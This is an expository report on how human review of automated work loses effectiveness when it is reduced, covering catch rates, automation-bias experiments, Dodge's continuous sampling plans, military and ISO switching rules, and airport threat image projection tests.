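# Human Quality Control When Automation Earns Less Review

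## What human review catches and how that changes when review is cut

Organisations that automate a task usually keep people on to check the results. Inspectors look over machine-made parts, radiologists read scans that software has already scored, and programmers read code that an AI system wrote. Checking takes time and money and most of it turns up nothing, so owners tend to check less when a system builds up a good record. Some write this into a rule, such as a sampling plan that lets a factory inspect fewer items after a run of good ones. Elsewhere, busy reviewers simply start to skim. Both are trust-based reductions, meaning rules or habits that reduce review as the system's record improves. The human checking that remains is the residual review.

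The effect of reduced review on errors depends on the system's quality-control capacity. This is the share of real errors that its checks find in time to correct, and it includes the ability to increase checking when needed. An error that passes every check and takes effect is an escaped error. Many reductions are sensible because a system with fewer faults needs less checking. But the evidence for reducing review usually comes from the review itself, so each cut leaves less evidence for the next decision.

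### Review share, catch rate and the power to act

An organisation can lose capacity in more than one way. It can lower the review share, which is the fraction of items that a person checks. Or the catch rate can fall, which is the probability that a reviewer who checks a faulty item notices the fault and stops it. If reviewers pick items at random and there is no other check, then

capacity = review share × catch rate

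and a team that checks half the items and catches 80% of the faults in them has a capacity of 40%.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, argues that a person can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. It warns about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes indicators for such conditions, such as the median time reviewers spend on an item compared with the time available for the decision. Time and authority also determine whether a company can restore review after cutting it. A company that has let half its inspectors go cannot return to full review on the day it finds a bad batch.

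Reviewing a small share of cases may catch a large share of the errors if reviewers look where they expect trouble. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food-benefit payments, with AI software that flags suspect cases and people who correct them. It assumes that the software flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, so together they correct 64% of detectable errors. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces that to 48%. In both of those runs, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target when people review only flagged cases. Adding ordinary review of other cases raises the count to 25 when the software has the lower rate and to 24 when the reviewers do. The 80% rate for human reviewers is assumed rather than measured, but stating it as a number lets readers see how the results change if it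 is too high.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

"Trust" can mean several things in discussions of automation. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, defines it as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as passing along a system's output without checking it. Reliability is how often a system gets a given task right.

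In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and circumstances determine how much of that intention becomes action. An inspector may therefore distrust a machine and still approve its parts without a proper check because the shift is understaffed.

Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, with overtrust exceeding the system's capabilities and distrust falling short of them. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in, and paper-mill operators who put the benefits of automated controllers at risk by rejecting them. Behaviour matters more than attitude in deciding how much to review, so the useful form of calibration is matching reliance on a system to its actual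 reliability on the task at hand, since a system can be good at one job and poor at the next. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how much a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. People can't make those distinctions from a single overall error rate for a system that does ten different jobs.

### A record that improves while more errors escape

Suppose an automated system produces 10,000 items, of which 100 (1%) are faulty. People check every item and catch 80% of the faults, so they find 80 and miss 20. The observed fault rate is 0.8%.

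The organisation now cuts review to a random 20% of items. The system's fault rate is unchanged, but the catch rate falls to 50%, perhaps because the reviewers have other duties and no longer expect to find anything. The 2,000 items they check contain about 20 faults. They find 10, an observed fault rate of 0.5%. Ninety faults escape, 10 in reviewed items and 80 in unreviewed ones.

| Review | Items checked | Faults among them | Catch rate | Faults found | Observed rate | Escaped errors |
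|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10,000 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 0.8% | 20 |
| 20%, same catch rate | 2,000 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 0.8% | 84 |
| 20%, lower catch rate | 2,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 0.5% | 90 |
| 5%, lower still | 500 | 5 | 40% | 2 | 0.4% | 98 |

Most of the harm comes from the smaller review share. With the catch rate still at 80%, 84 errors would escape, so the weaker reviewing adds only 6. But the weaker reviewing is what makes the record look better, because

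observed rate = fault rate × catch rate

and the review share does not appear in that product at all. Cutting the share leaves the observed rate where it was while escaped errors quadruple. Any drop in the catch rate then looks like an improvement in the system.

A manager who sees only the 0.5% cannot tell whether the system's fault rate changed or the share of faults that reviewers catch did. Reviewers would also find 10 faults in 2,000 items if the fault rate had improved to 0.625% and they still caught 80% of faults. Chance could also account for some of the drop. If neither rate had changed, reviewers would find 16 faults on average, and they would find 10 or fewer about 8% of the time.

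A rule that lowers the review share whenever the observed error rate falls would respond to the drop from 0.8% to 0.5% by cutting review again, to 5% of items in the last row of the table. If the catch rate also slips to 40%, the observed rate drops to 0.4% and the rule calls for a further cut, even though 98 of the 100 errors now escape. The rule would track the system's performance properly if the catch rate held constant, but when the catch rate falls, it rewards people for finding fewer errors.

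The example is biased in one respect because it holds the fault rate constant, whereas real organisations mostly cut review because they think the system has improved. At a capacity of 10%, escaped errors stay at 20 only if the system makes about 22 faults in 10,000 items, a fault rate of 0.22%, down from 1%. An organisation that could show an improvement of that size would have a fair case for the cut, but the observed rate alone would not be enough to show it.

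It would need the catch rate as well, since dividing the observed rate by the catch rate gives back the true fault rate (0.5% divided by 50% is 1%). One way to measure it is a seeded test, a known fault that somebody places in a reviewer's normal work. The result can flatter the reviewers, though, and Ghanem's analysis of AI systems that write and test software gives the reason. Call the probability that the maker introduces a fault in situation *x* b(*x*), and the probability that the checker then misses it t(*x*). Averaged over all situations, the chance that a fault gets through is

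P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first term is the error rate multiplied by the miss rate. The covariance is positive whenever the maker and the checker tend to find the same cases hard.

Suppose the 10,000 items in the earlier full-review example are split into an easy half and a hard half. In the easy half, 0.2% of items have faults and reviewers miss 5% of those faults. In the hard half, the rates are 1.8% and 35%. The averages are still 1% and 20%, and a test with faults seeded evenly across both halves would still show an 80% catch rate. But 90 of the 100 real faults are in the hard half, so reviewers miss about 32 faults, compared with the 20 expected from multiplying the averages. Ghanem calls the ratio of these two numbers, here 1.6, the coincident-failure ratio. He adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

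### How an automated aid changes what people notice

The example assumed that the catch rate would fall, but whether it does is an empirical question. One reason to expect a fall is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect would set in as a system improved and its faults became rarer. The effect cannot explain the drop in the example, because random sampling leaves faults just as common among the items people check.

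Other reasons come from how people behave around a machine that mostly works. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it usually works. Automation bias is accepting a system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The two overlap because someone who has stopped watching the gauges will also assume that no alarm means no problem. Researchers call it an omission error when a person misses a problem that the system failed to report, and a commission error when a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite evidence against it.

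Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared omission errors with and without an automated aid in an experiment they published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes the design. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for six others.

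Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, with the correct readings on the screen in front of them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages in its account of the published paper. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses works out at 59%.)

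The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. On the 88 events where the aid worked, the aided students got 83.03 right and the unaided students 71.85. The aid therefore gained them about eleven correct responses on those events and lost them about six on the other 12. At those rates, and if every error mattered equally, the aid would stop improving overall results once it failed on roughly one event in five. Errors seldom matter equally, and an aid that helps with routine events but leads people to miss the occasional engine fire could still do more harm than good.

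On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it heavily even though their beliefs leaned towards what Lee and See call distrust. Aviation Today describes something similar among pilots in a related simulator trial. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking reviewers how far they trust a system is probably a poor way to find out how closely they check it.

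The subjects were students with little at stake, the sessions were short, and the aid failed on 12% of events, a high rate for a system in service. The experiment also varied whether people had an aid, but not the share of work they reviewed. It still shows that catch rates depend on the working arrangement as well as on the person, because the events and the screen were otherwise the same for both groups.

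In a second experiment, Skitka put 144 students in crews of one or two, gave half the crews a "Verify" prompt with every instruction, and varied the training. Crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events on average, and neither the second person, nor the prompt, nor any form of training changed that. Students did follow fewer wrong instructions when automation bias was explained to them beforehand, 2.59 of six compared with 3.84 under normal training. Telling them only that they must verify made no reliable difference. The second crew member had arithmetic to do as well as monitoring, so the experiment did not test two dedicated reviewers.

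Newer studies of AI advice find related effects but don't always cover omissions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, counts only cases where respondents followed wrong advice. Its design gave them no chance to make an omission error, the kind that matters most when a reviewer looks only at what a system has flagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort or when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI. The effort finding is directly relevant to residual review, where an organisation may have cut the time spent on each item as well as the number of items reviewed.

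### The practice that reviewers lose

Attention can recover within a shift, but skill takes longer. The standard argument about skill loss comes from Bainbridge (1983), who wrote in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plant operators who used to run a process by hand and now watch a computer run it. She argues that their manual skills deteriorate without use. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people readily retrieve what they use often, and they build that knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. An operator who was once expert may therefore be inexperienced by the time the automation fails, which is also when the job is hardest, because something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work.

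Bainbridge thought the first generation of automated plants was "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. She also doubted that operators would monitor well, citing vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Keeping a log would not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was not possible, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

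This reasoning comes from process control, is backed by scattered studies, and applies only partly to item-by-item review. A reviewer who still examines 2,000 items from start to finish gets far more practice than an operator who watches a steady dial. The argument gets stronger as the review share nears zero, or as reviewers shift from examining items to approving them. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim that this is already happening to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. They argue that users who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, and that long use of the systems wears down the skills that supervision needs. If they are right, an organisation that cuts review and later restores it may find that its reviewers catch less than they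 did before the cut.

This evidence doesn't establish how large the effect is in a real workplace, or even its direction, since the aided students did better overall. That requires looking at organisations that have changed how much people check. Did more errors escape, or did the automation catch enough to make up for the missing reviewers? Could anyone measure the remaining review, or was the only evidence what the remaining reviewers happened to find? Where a reduction went well or badly, what should the organisation have had to show before making it, and what should have made it restore the reviewers?

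## Factory sampling plans that relax after a run of good items

In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a plan for inspecting goods that come off a production line one at a time. The plan sets in advance how many items in a row must be good before inspectors check fewer, how many fewer they then check, and what brings full inspection back. Under certain assumptions, it also limits the share of bad items that leave the factory, whatever the state of the production process. The US military later wrote the plan into a standard, which was last revised in 1988, according to SQC Online's *Military Standard 1235C*.

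### How Dodge's plan works

Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, give the procedure in four steps:

1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row are free of defects.
2. From then on, inspect only a fraction *f* of the items, choosing them in a way that gives an unbiased sample.
3. On finding a defective item, return immediately to inspecting everything, until another *i* items in a row are good.
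4. Repair each defective item or replace it with a good one.

Suppose *i* is 100 and *f* is 1/20. Inspectors check everything until they have passed 100 items in a row, then check one item in 20 until they find a defect. The amount of inspection depends on the defect rate, *p*. Dodge assumed that *p* stays constant and that a defect in one item doesn't change the chance of a defect in the next.

The first quantity to work out is the average length of a spell of full inspection. Let u_j be the average number of items it takes to get *j* good ones in a row. Extending a run from *j* − 1 to *j* takes one more item, and with probability *p* that item is bad and the count starts again from zero. So

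u_j = u_(j−1) + 1 + p × u_j

Starting from u_0 = 0 and writing *q* for 1 − *p*, the average for a run of *i* is u = (1 − q^i)/(p × q^i). A spell of sampling is simpler. Inspectors examine 1/*p* items on average before they find a defect, and because they examine only a fraction *f*, v = 1/(f × p) items go by in that time. They inspect all of the first spell and a fraction *f* of the second, which gives the average fraction inspected:

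F = (u + f × v)/(u + v) = f/[f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

*F* is the long-run review share. If inspectors notice every defect in the items they check, defects get out only in unchecked items, so the outgoing defect rate is p(1 − *F*). In that case, *F* is also the plan's quality-control capacity.

With a defect rate of 2.5%, full inspection lasts for about 463 items and sampling for about 800. Inspectors check 40 of those 800. Over both phases, they check 503 of 1,263 items, or 40%, and 1.5% of outgoing items are defective.

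That is close to the plan's highest outgoing defect rate. At a defect rate of 0.5%, inspectors check only 8% of items, but there are few defects to let through, and the outgoing rate is 0.46%. At 5%, they keep finding defects and seldom stop full inspection, so they check 90% of items and the outgoing rate is again about 0.5%. Quality engineers call the peak between these points the average outgoing quality limit. It is useful because a factory can quote it without knowing its own defect rate. These figures are long-run averages, though. Mayureesawan simulated production runs of 200 to 15,000 items and found that the formulas were very good approximations for runs of at least 2,000.

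### When quality depends on inspection

The 1.5% limit is guaranteed only for a process in "statistical control", which Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability of a defect and independence between items. Real processes drift, and tools wear out. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that Dodge's procedure still guarantees a limit without this assumption, though the limit is different.

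The worst case is a process that is good under full inspection and bad under sampling. If *k* is 1/*f* (20 here), an inspector has a 1 in *k* chance of picking each defective item during sampling. On average, *k* − 1 defects, or 19 in the example, get out before inspectors find one, whatever the defect rate.

Those 19 defects make up the largest share of output when the whole cycle is as short as possible. Full inspection is shortest when every item is good, which takes *i* items. Sampling is shortest when every item is bad, which takes *k* items on average. The worst long-run outgoing rate is therefore

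(k − 1)/(k + i) = 19/120 ≈ 16%

or more than ten times the limit for a constant process. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, a review of these plans, gives Lieberman's limit as (1/f − 1)/(1/f + i), which is the same expression. It holds both when inspectors pick each item with probability *f* and when they pick one at random from each group of *k*. It would not hold if they simply took every 20th item, because a process with the same rhythm could keep its defects out of the sample for good.

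White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class of Continuous…*, treats the worst case as a game in which Nature decides when to submit defective items. Hryniewicz likens this opponent to an all-knowing "evil demon" and notes that critics find the conditions hardly realistic. He prefers Hillier's 1964 model, in which a process runs at an acceptable level and then suddenly gets worse. Hillier's formula gives the number of extra defects that such a jump can let through, beyond the normal allowance of 1.5% of items. With *i* = 100 and *f* = 1/20, that number is about 17.5 however severe the jump, so the plan works well when a machine breaks once.

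The plan works less well when the defect rate depends on the level of inspection, which can happen even if nobody is trying to defeat the plan. People may work more carefully when they know every item will be checked. Suppose the defect rate is 0.5% under full inspection and 5% under sampling. Full inspection then lasts about 130 items and sampling about 400, and the usual 19 defects get through in each cycle. The outgoing defect rate is 19/530, or 3.6%, more than twice the plan's stated limit. Anybody who judged the process by its record under full inspection would estimate a defect rate of 0.5%.

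The choice of *i* and *f* matters a lot. Many pairs give the same limit for a constant process, and a table by Shankar and Mohapatra lists some of them. For a limit of 1%, a factory could wait for 459 good items and then inspect about one in 1,250, or wait for 91 and then inspect about one in seven. Lieberman's formula gives a worst case of about 73% for the first plan and 6% for the second. The two plans share the 1% limit only under the assumption that the process stays the same when items aren't being inspected.

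Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz had already pointed out in 1945 that Dodge's limit fails when quality varies, and they proposed a plan that avoids the problem. It divides production into fixed groups and caps the defects that can escape from each. In one version, a group has 64 segments of 20 items, and inspectors check one random item per segment. At the first defect, they inspect all the remaining segments in the group. On average, no more than 19 defects can escape from 1,280 items, so the limit is 1.5% for any process. But the plan requires more inspection when quality is good. At a steady defect rate of 0.5%, inspectors would check about 18.5% of items, compared with 8% under Dodge's plan.

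### When inspectors miss defects

All of this supposes perfect inspectors. Suppose instead that they have a catch rate *c*, and that they never reject a good item. A defect then interrupts a run of good items only if somebody notices it, so *cp* replaces *p* in the formula for the fraction inspected:

F = f/[f + (1 − f)(1 − cp)^i]

Inspectors stop a share *cF* of the defects, so the outgoing defect rate is p(1 − cF). The table compares perfect inspectors with inspectors who catch half the defects in the items they check, again with *i* = 100 and *f* = 1/20.

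| Defect rate | Share inspected, *c* = 100% | Outgoing rate, *c* = 100% | Share inspected, *c* = 50% | Outgoing rate, *c* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.46% | 6% | 0.48% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% | 8% | 0.96% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.51% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 0.005% | 90% | 5.5% |

At a defect rate of 2.5%, halving the inspectors' catch rate raises the outgoing defect rate from 1.5% to 2.3%. If inspectors had kept checking 40% of items, it would have risen only to 2.0%. The rest of the increase comes from the plan itself, which treats each missed defect as a good item and counts it toward reducing inspection. The share of defects caught falls by a factor of five, from 40% to 8%.

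The lower rows are worse. With perfect inspectors, Dodge's plan is very safe when the process is very bad, because they end up checking nearly everything. With a catch rate of 50%, even full inspection lets half the defects through, so the 1.5% limit no longer holds. It also fails with a catch rate of 80%, since a defect rate of 10% would lead to an outgoing rate of about 2%.

The plan's own records would not show any of this, because a 5% defect rate with half the defects missed produces the same inspection results, and the same 40% share inspected, as a 2.5% defect rate with none missed. The earlier example of 10,000 items had the same problem. A factory that wants to use the corrected formula has to measure *c* some other way, for instance with seeded tests.

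Wrongly rejecting good items creates extra work. If inspectors reject 1% of good items in a process with a 0.5% defect rate, they end up inspecting about 19% of items instead of 8%. The incentives are also awkward, even for honest staff, because overlooking a defect during sampling adds no work that day, while reporting it commits the team to at least 100 inspections in a row, as many as it would otherwise do over the next 2,000 items.

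Researchers have studied inspection error for decades. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a doctoral dissertation on sampling from batches, criticizes sampling theory for traditionally assuming error-free inspection despite considerable evidence that most inspection is prone to error. For Dodge's plan, Barbosa-Correa and Galindo-Pacheco (2014), in *Analysis of CSP-1 Under Infallible and Fallible Inspection Systems*, find the plan with the lowest expected total cost under two models, one with perfect inspection and one without. They compare the results and discuss the harm of ignoring inspection errors. Because the correction is simple, there is little excuse for omitting it.

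### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Many goods arrive in batches, which the standards call lots. An inspector takes a random sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. The best-known rules for adjusting the sample come from the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E. They cover records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods. The Army stopped supporting the standard in 1995, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*. ISO 2859-1 is the international standard derived from it.

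Both standards start with normal inspection. MIL-STD-105E allows reduced inspection when the last ten lots have all passed, their samples contained few enough defects in total, production is steady, and the people in charge want the reduction. ISO 2859-1 uses a score and requires 30 points for reduced inspection. If the sampling plan allows two or more defective items in a sample, each lot that would also have passed at the next stricter quality level adds 3 points. If the plan allows none or one, each accepted lot adds 2. Any other result resets the score to zero. A supplier therefore needs ten good lots in a row under the first kind of plan, or fifteen under the second.

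Under both standards, a single rejected lot ends reduced inspection. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows this for the international standard. MIL-STD-105E also requires a return to normal inspection if production becomes irregular or stops for a while, even if every lot has passed. This is sensible because a good record is evidence about the conditions that produced it. The military standard also applies the switching rules separately to each class of defect, so a supplier with flawless paintwork does not earn lighter checks on its welds. Lee and See call this kind of distinction functional specificity.

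Inspection can also be tightened, which happens after two rejections within five consecutive lots and ends after five accepted lots in a row. If five lots fail during tightened inspection, inspection under MIL-STD-105E stops until the supplier has corrected the problem.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* works through a case with lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an acceptable quality level of 1.5%, the highest average defect rate that counts as satisfactory. The sample sizes and acceptance numbers below are from the ISO standard. The probabilities follow from the binomial distribution if inspectors make no mistakes.

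| Inspection | Sample size | Most defective items allowed | Chance of passing at 1.5% defective | Chance of passing at 5% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 88% | 12% |
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 99% | 40% |
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | 99% | 76% |

The last row shows why one rejected lot is enough to end reduced inspection. Under reduced inspection, a supplier at the acceptable level fails less than 1% of the time, while a supplier whose lots are 5% defective fails about 24% of the time. A rejection is therefore about 36 times as likely from the bad supplier. A supplier that slips to 5% already gets about three bad lots through, on average, before the first rejection, and waiting for a second would let more through. A false alarm does much less harm, because inspectors only have to check 75 extra items per lot for about ten lots before the supplier returns to reduced inspection.

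Missed defects weaken these rules as they weaken Dodge's. If inspectors catch half of the defects in a sample, a lot that is 5% defective looks like one that is 2.5% defective, and its chance of passing normal inspection rises from 40% to 91%. Organisations can also undermine the scheme by adopting the smaller samples for the saving and ignoring the rules for returning to larger ones. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that both the supplier and the customer lose their protection if nobody follows the switching rules.

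Skip-lot sampling relaxes inspection further by applying Dodge's plan to lots instead of single items, as SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* explains. After enough accepted lots in a row, inspectors open only a fraction of those that follow, and they return to checking every lot at the first rejection. Most lots therefore go unsampled, whereas reduced inspection still takes a small sample from each. If inspectors open one lot in four and apply the normal plan to it, a supplier that slips to 5% defective gets between five and six lots through before the first rejection, compared with about three under reduced inspection. However, inspectors check only about 31 items per lot on average, compared with 50 under reduced inspection.

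### The way back to full inspection

Under Dodge's formulas, full inspection starts with the next item after a defect. In the example, this increases the inspectors' workload twentyfold, and at a defect rate of 2.5% it happens about once every 1,263 items. Hryniewicz calls this rule the weakest point of the plan because such frequent changes cause serious organisational problems. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, likewise describes the abrupt switch as an inconvenience that others had already pointed out.

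Statisticians have proposed several less strict versions. In one that Dodge and Mary Torrey published in 1951, inspectors keep sampling after a first defect and return to full inspection only if they find another soon afterwards, usually within the next *i* sampled items. An isolated defect therefore doesn't trigger full inspection, but more defects get through. At a defect rate of 2.5%, with *i* and *f* unchanged, the outgoing rate rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%. A further version has inspectors check the next four items after any defect, to guard against a sudden drop in quality.

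*Multi-Level Continuous Sampling Plans* (Lieberman and Solomon, 1955) reduces inspection in steps. After each run of good items, inspectors move from checking everything to checking a fraction *f*, then *f*², then *f*³, and a defect moves them back one level. With *f* at one half, they would check a half, then a quarter, then an eighth. The steps are easier to staff, but if the process goes wrong at the lowest level, defects have several more chances to get through before full inspection returns. In a stricter variant from 1957, inspectors go straight back to checking everything after any defect.

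Yuri Belyaev's 1975 plan changes the other half of the rule, which sets how a process earns less inspection. Each defect that inspectors find during full inspection raises the number of good items they need in a row before they can stop. With *i* at 100 and a steady defect rate of 1% or more, the process eventually stays under full inspection permanently. Under Dodge's plan, a process with a 1% defect rate spends most of its time under sampling, because a run of 100 good items eventually occurs by chance and the earlier failures no longer count.

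All of these versions depend on having inspectors available when full inspection must resume. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 items before it can bring inspectors back, and keeps sampling one item in 20 in the meantime. If the defect rate has jumped to 10%, about 95 defects escape during the delay, on top of the 19 that escape before anyone finds the first one. If full inspection never resumes, the limit no longer holds and 95% of all defects escape, whatever the defect rate. A factory that staffs for the average share inspected, which is 40% at a defect rate of 2.5%, therefore has too few inspectors when the plan requires full inspection.

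## Airport baggage screening and tests hidden in the work

Airports use seeded tests to measure their inspectors' catch rate, as a factory using Dodge's plan would need to do. The officers who check X-ray images of passengers' bags, known as screeners, occasionally see a bag with a fake weapon in it, and a computer records whether they report it. Real bombs and guns are so rare that an airport would learn very little about its screeners by waiting for them. Their rarity also makes them harder to find when they do appear.

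### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which people searched artificial baggage images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. Training does not remove it; in 2013 Wolfe and other colleagues found it in newly trained US airport screeners. A burst of images with frequent targets made those screeners more willing to report a target, even after targets became rare again, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016).

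Wolfe and Van Wert explain the effect with two thresholds: how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target, and how long they will search before calling an image clear. When targets are rare, people want more evidence and give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) cites eye-tracking evidence that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. So a screener can miss a gun even after looking straight at it, or because they never looked there.

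A stricter threshold is different from a loss of ability. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, measures ability as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the catch rate, the false-alarm rate is the share of clear images that a person reports, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A screener with a d′ of 2.5 who misses 7% of weapons raises false alarms on about 15% of clear bags. If they become stricter about what they report and miss 30% of weapons, their false alarms fall to about 2.4%. In 1,000 bags with 10 weapons, the lenient approach leads to about one miss and 151 false alarms, and the strict approach to three misses and 24 false alarms. The strict screener makes far fewer mistakes in total, but the strict approach isn't sensible here because a missed weapon is much worse than an unnecessary bag search.

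*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's threshold for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare than when about half of the images had one. Their ability to tell targets from clutter did not change consistently, and the analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

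Feedback after every image increased the shift by about another standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that an image was clear, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. In some newer experiments, on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only when people received feedback. Reviewers of an automated system rarely find out whether they were right to pass each item, so studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how much these reviewers miss.

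The average may also be too high because of missing results. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, although real threats in baggage are much rarer. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size in a given workplace is uncertain.

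### When a better system has errors that are harder to see

In reviews of automated work, the targets are the system's errors, which become rarer as the system improves. A smartphone game gives some idea of how much harder they could then be to find. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, in which players look for illegal items in bags. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

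If reviewers who check everything behaved like these players, they would miss 8 faults from a system that makes 100 in 10,000 items. They would miss about 7 from an improved version that makes 10, so a tenfold improvement in the system would barely change the number of errors that take effect. This is an extreme case. The players were not professionals, and the rarest items may have been hard to recognise for other reasons. But even a milder fall in the catch rate would cancel part of the improvement, and an organisation that assumed a constant catch rate would not expect this.

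Mitroff describes players as sensitive to how often each particular item appeared. A reviewer who often finds spelling mistakes in a system's output may therefore still be poorly prepared for a dangerous kind of error that occurs once a year. Software that picks out suspicious items should help, because faults are more common among the items people then see. But anyone who spot-checks the remaining items will encounter faults even less often.

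### How threat image projection works

Airports run seeded tests using threat image projection, or TIP. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife at a random position in the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the fake, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. The system records each fake as a hit or a miss.

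These fakes appear in 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). At the European airport in that study, the figure was 2.9%, or about one bag in 34. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training. They must also pass a test before they return to screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their results.

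A screener's hit rate can affect their job, but it depends partly on luck, because one screener may get a large gun in an empty tray and another a small bomb behind a laptop. Buser and colleagues examined about 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners over four years and measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. If nearly everyone finds nearly every fake, the scores are too close together to separate good screeners from weak ones.

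A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a result has consequences for an individual. They also found that reliability grows with the number of tests as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If *r* is the reliability of one set of tests, a set *k* times as long has a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If 100 fakes give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 fakes and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At one fake in every 34 bags, a screener would have to check more than 13,000 bags to see 390 fakes. The airport showed each screener an average of roughly 200 fakes per half-year, which would support a reliability of about 0.8. Scores with that reliability are a reasonable basis for offering a screener extra training but a weak basis for dismissal.

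### What makes the results valid

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues checked the TIP scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better TIP scores were more likely to catch the items. The tests covered 474 screeners, or about two and a half tests each, which is far too few to judge individuals but enough in total to check whether TIP, the cheaper test, works. An earlier comparison by Mitroff and others found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another, so the larger study is useful support.

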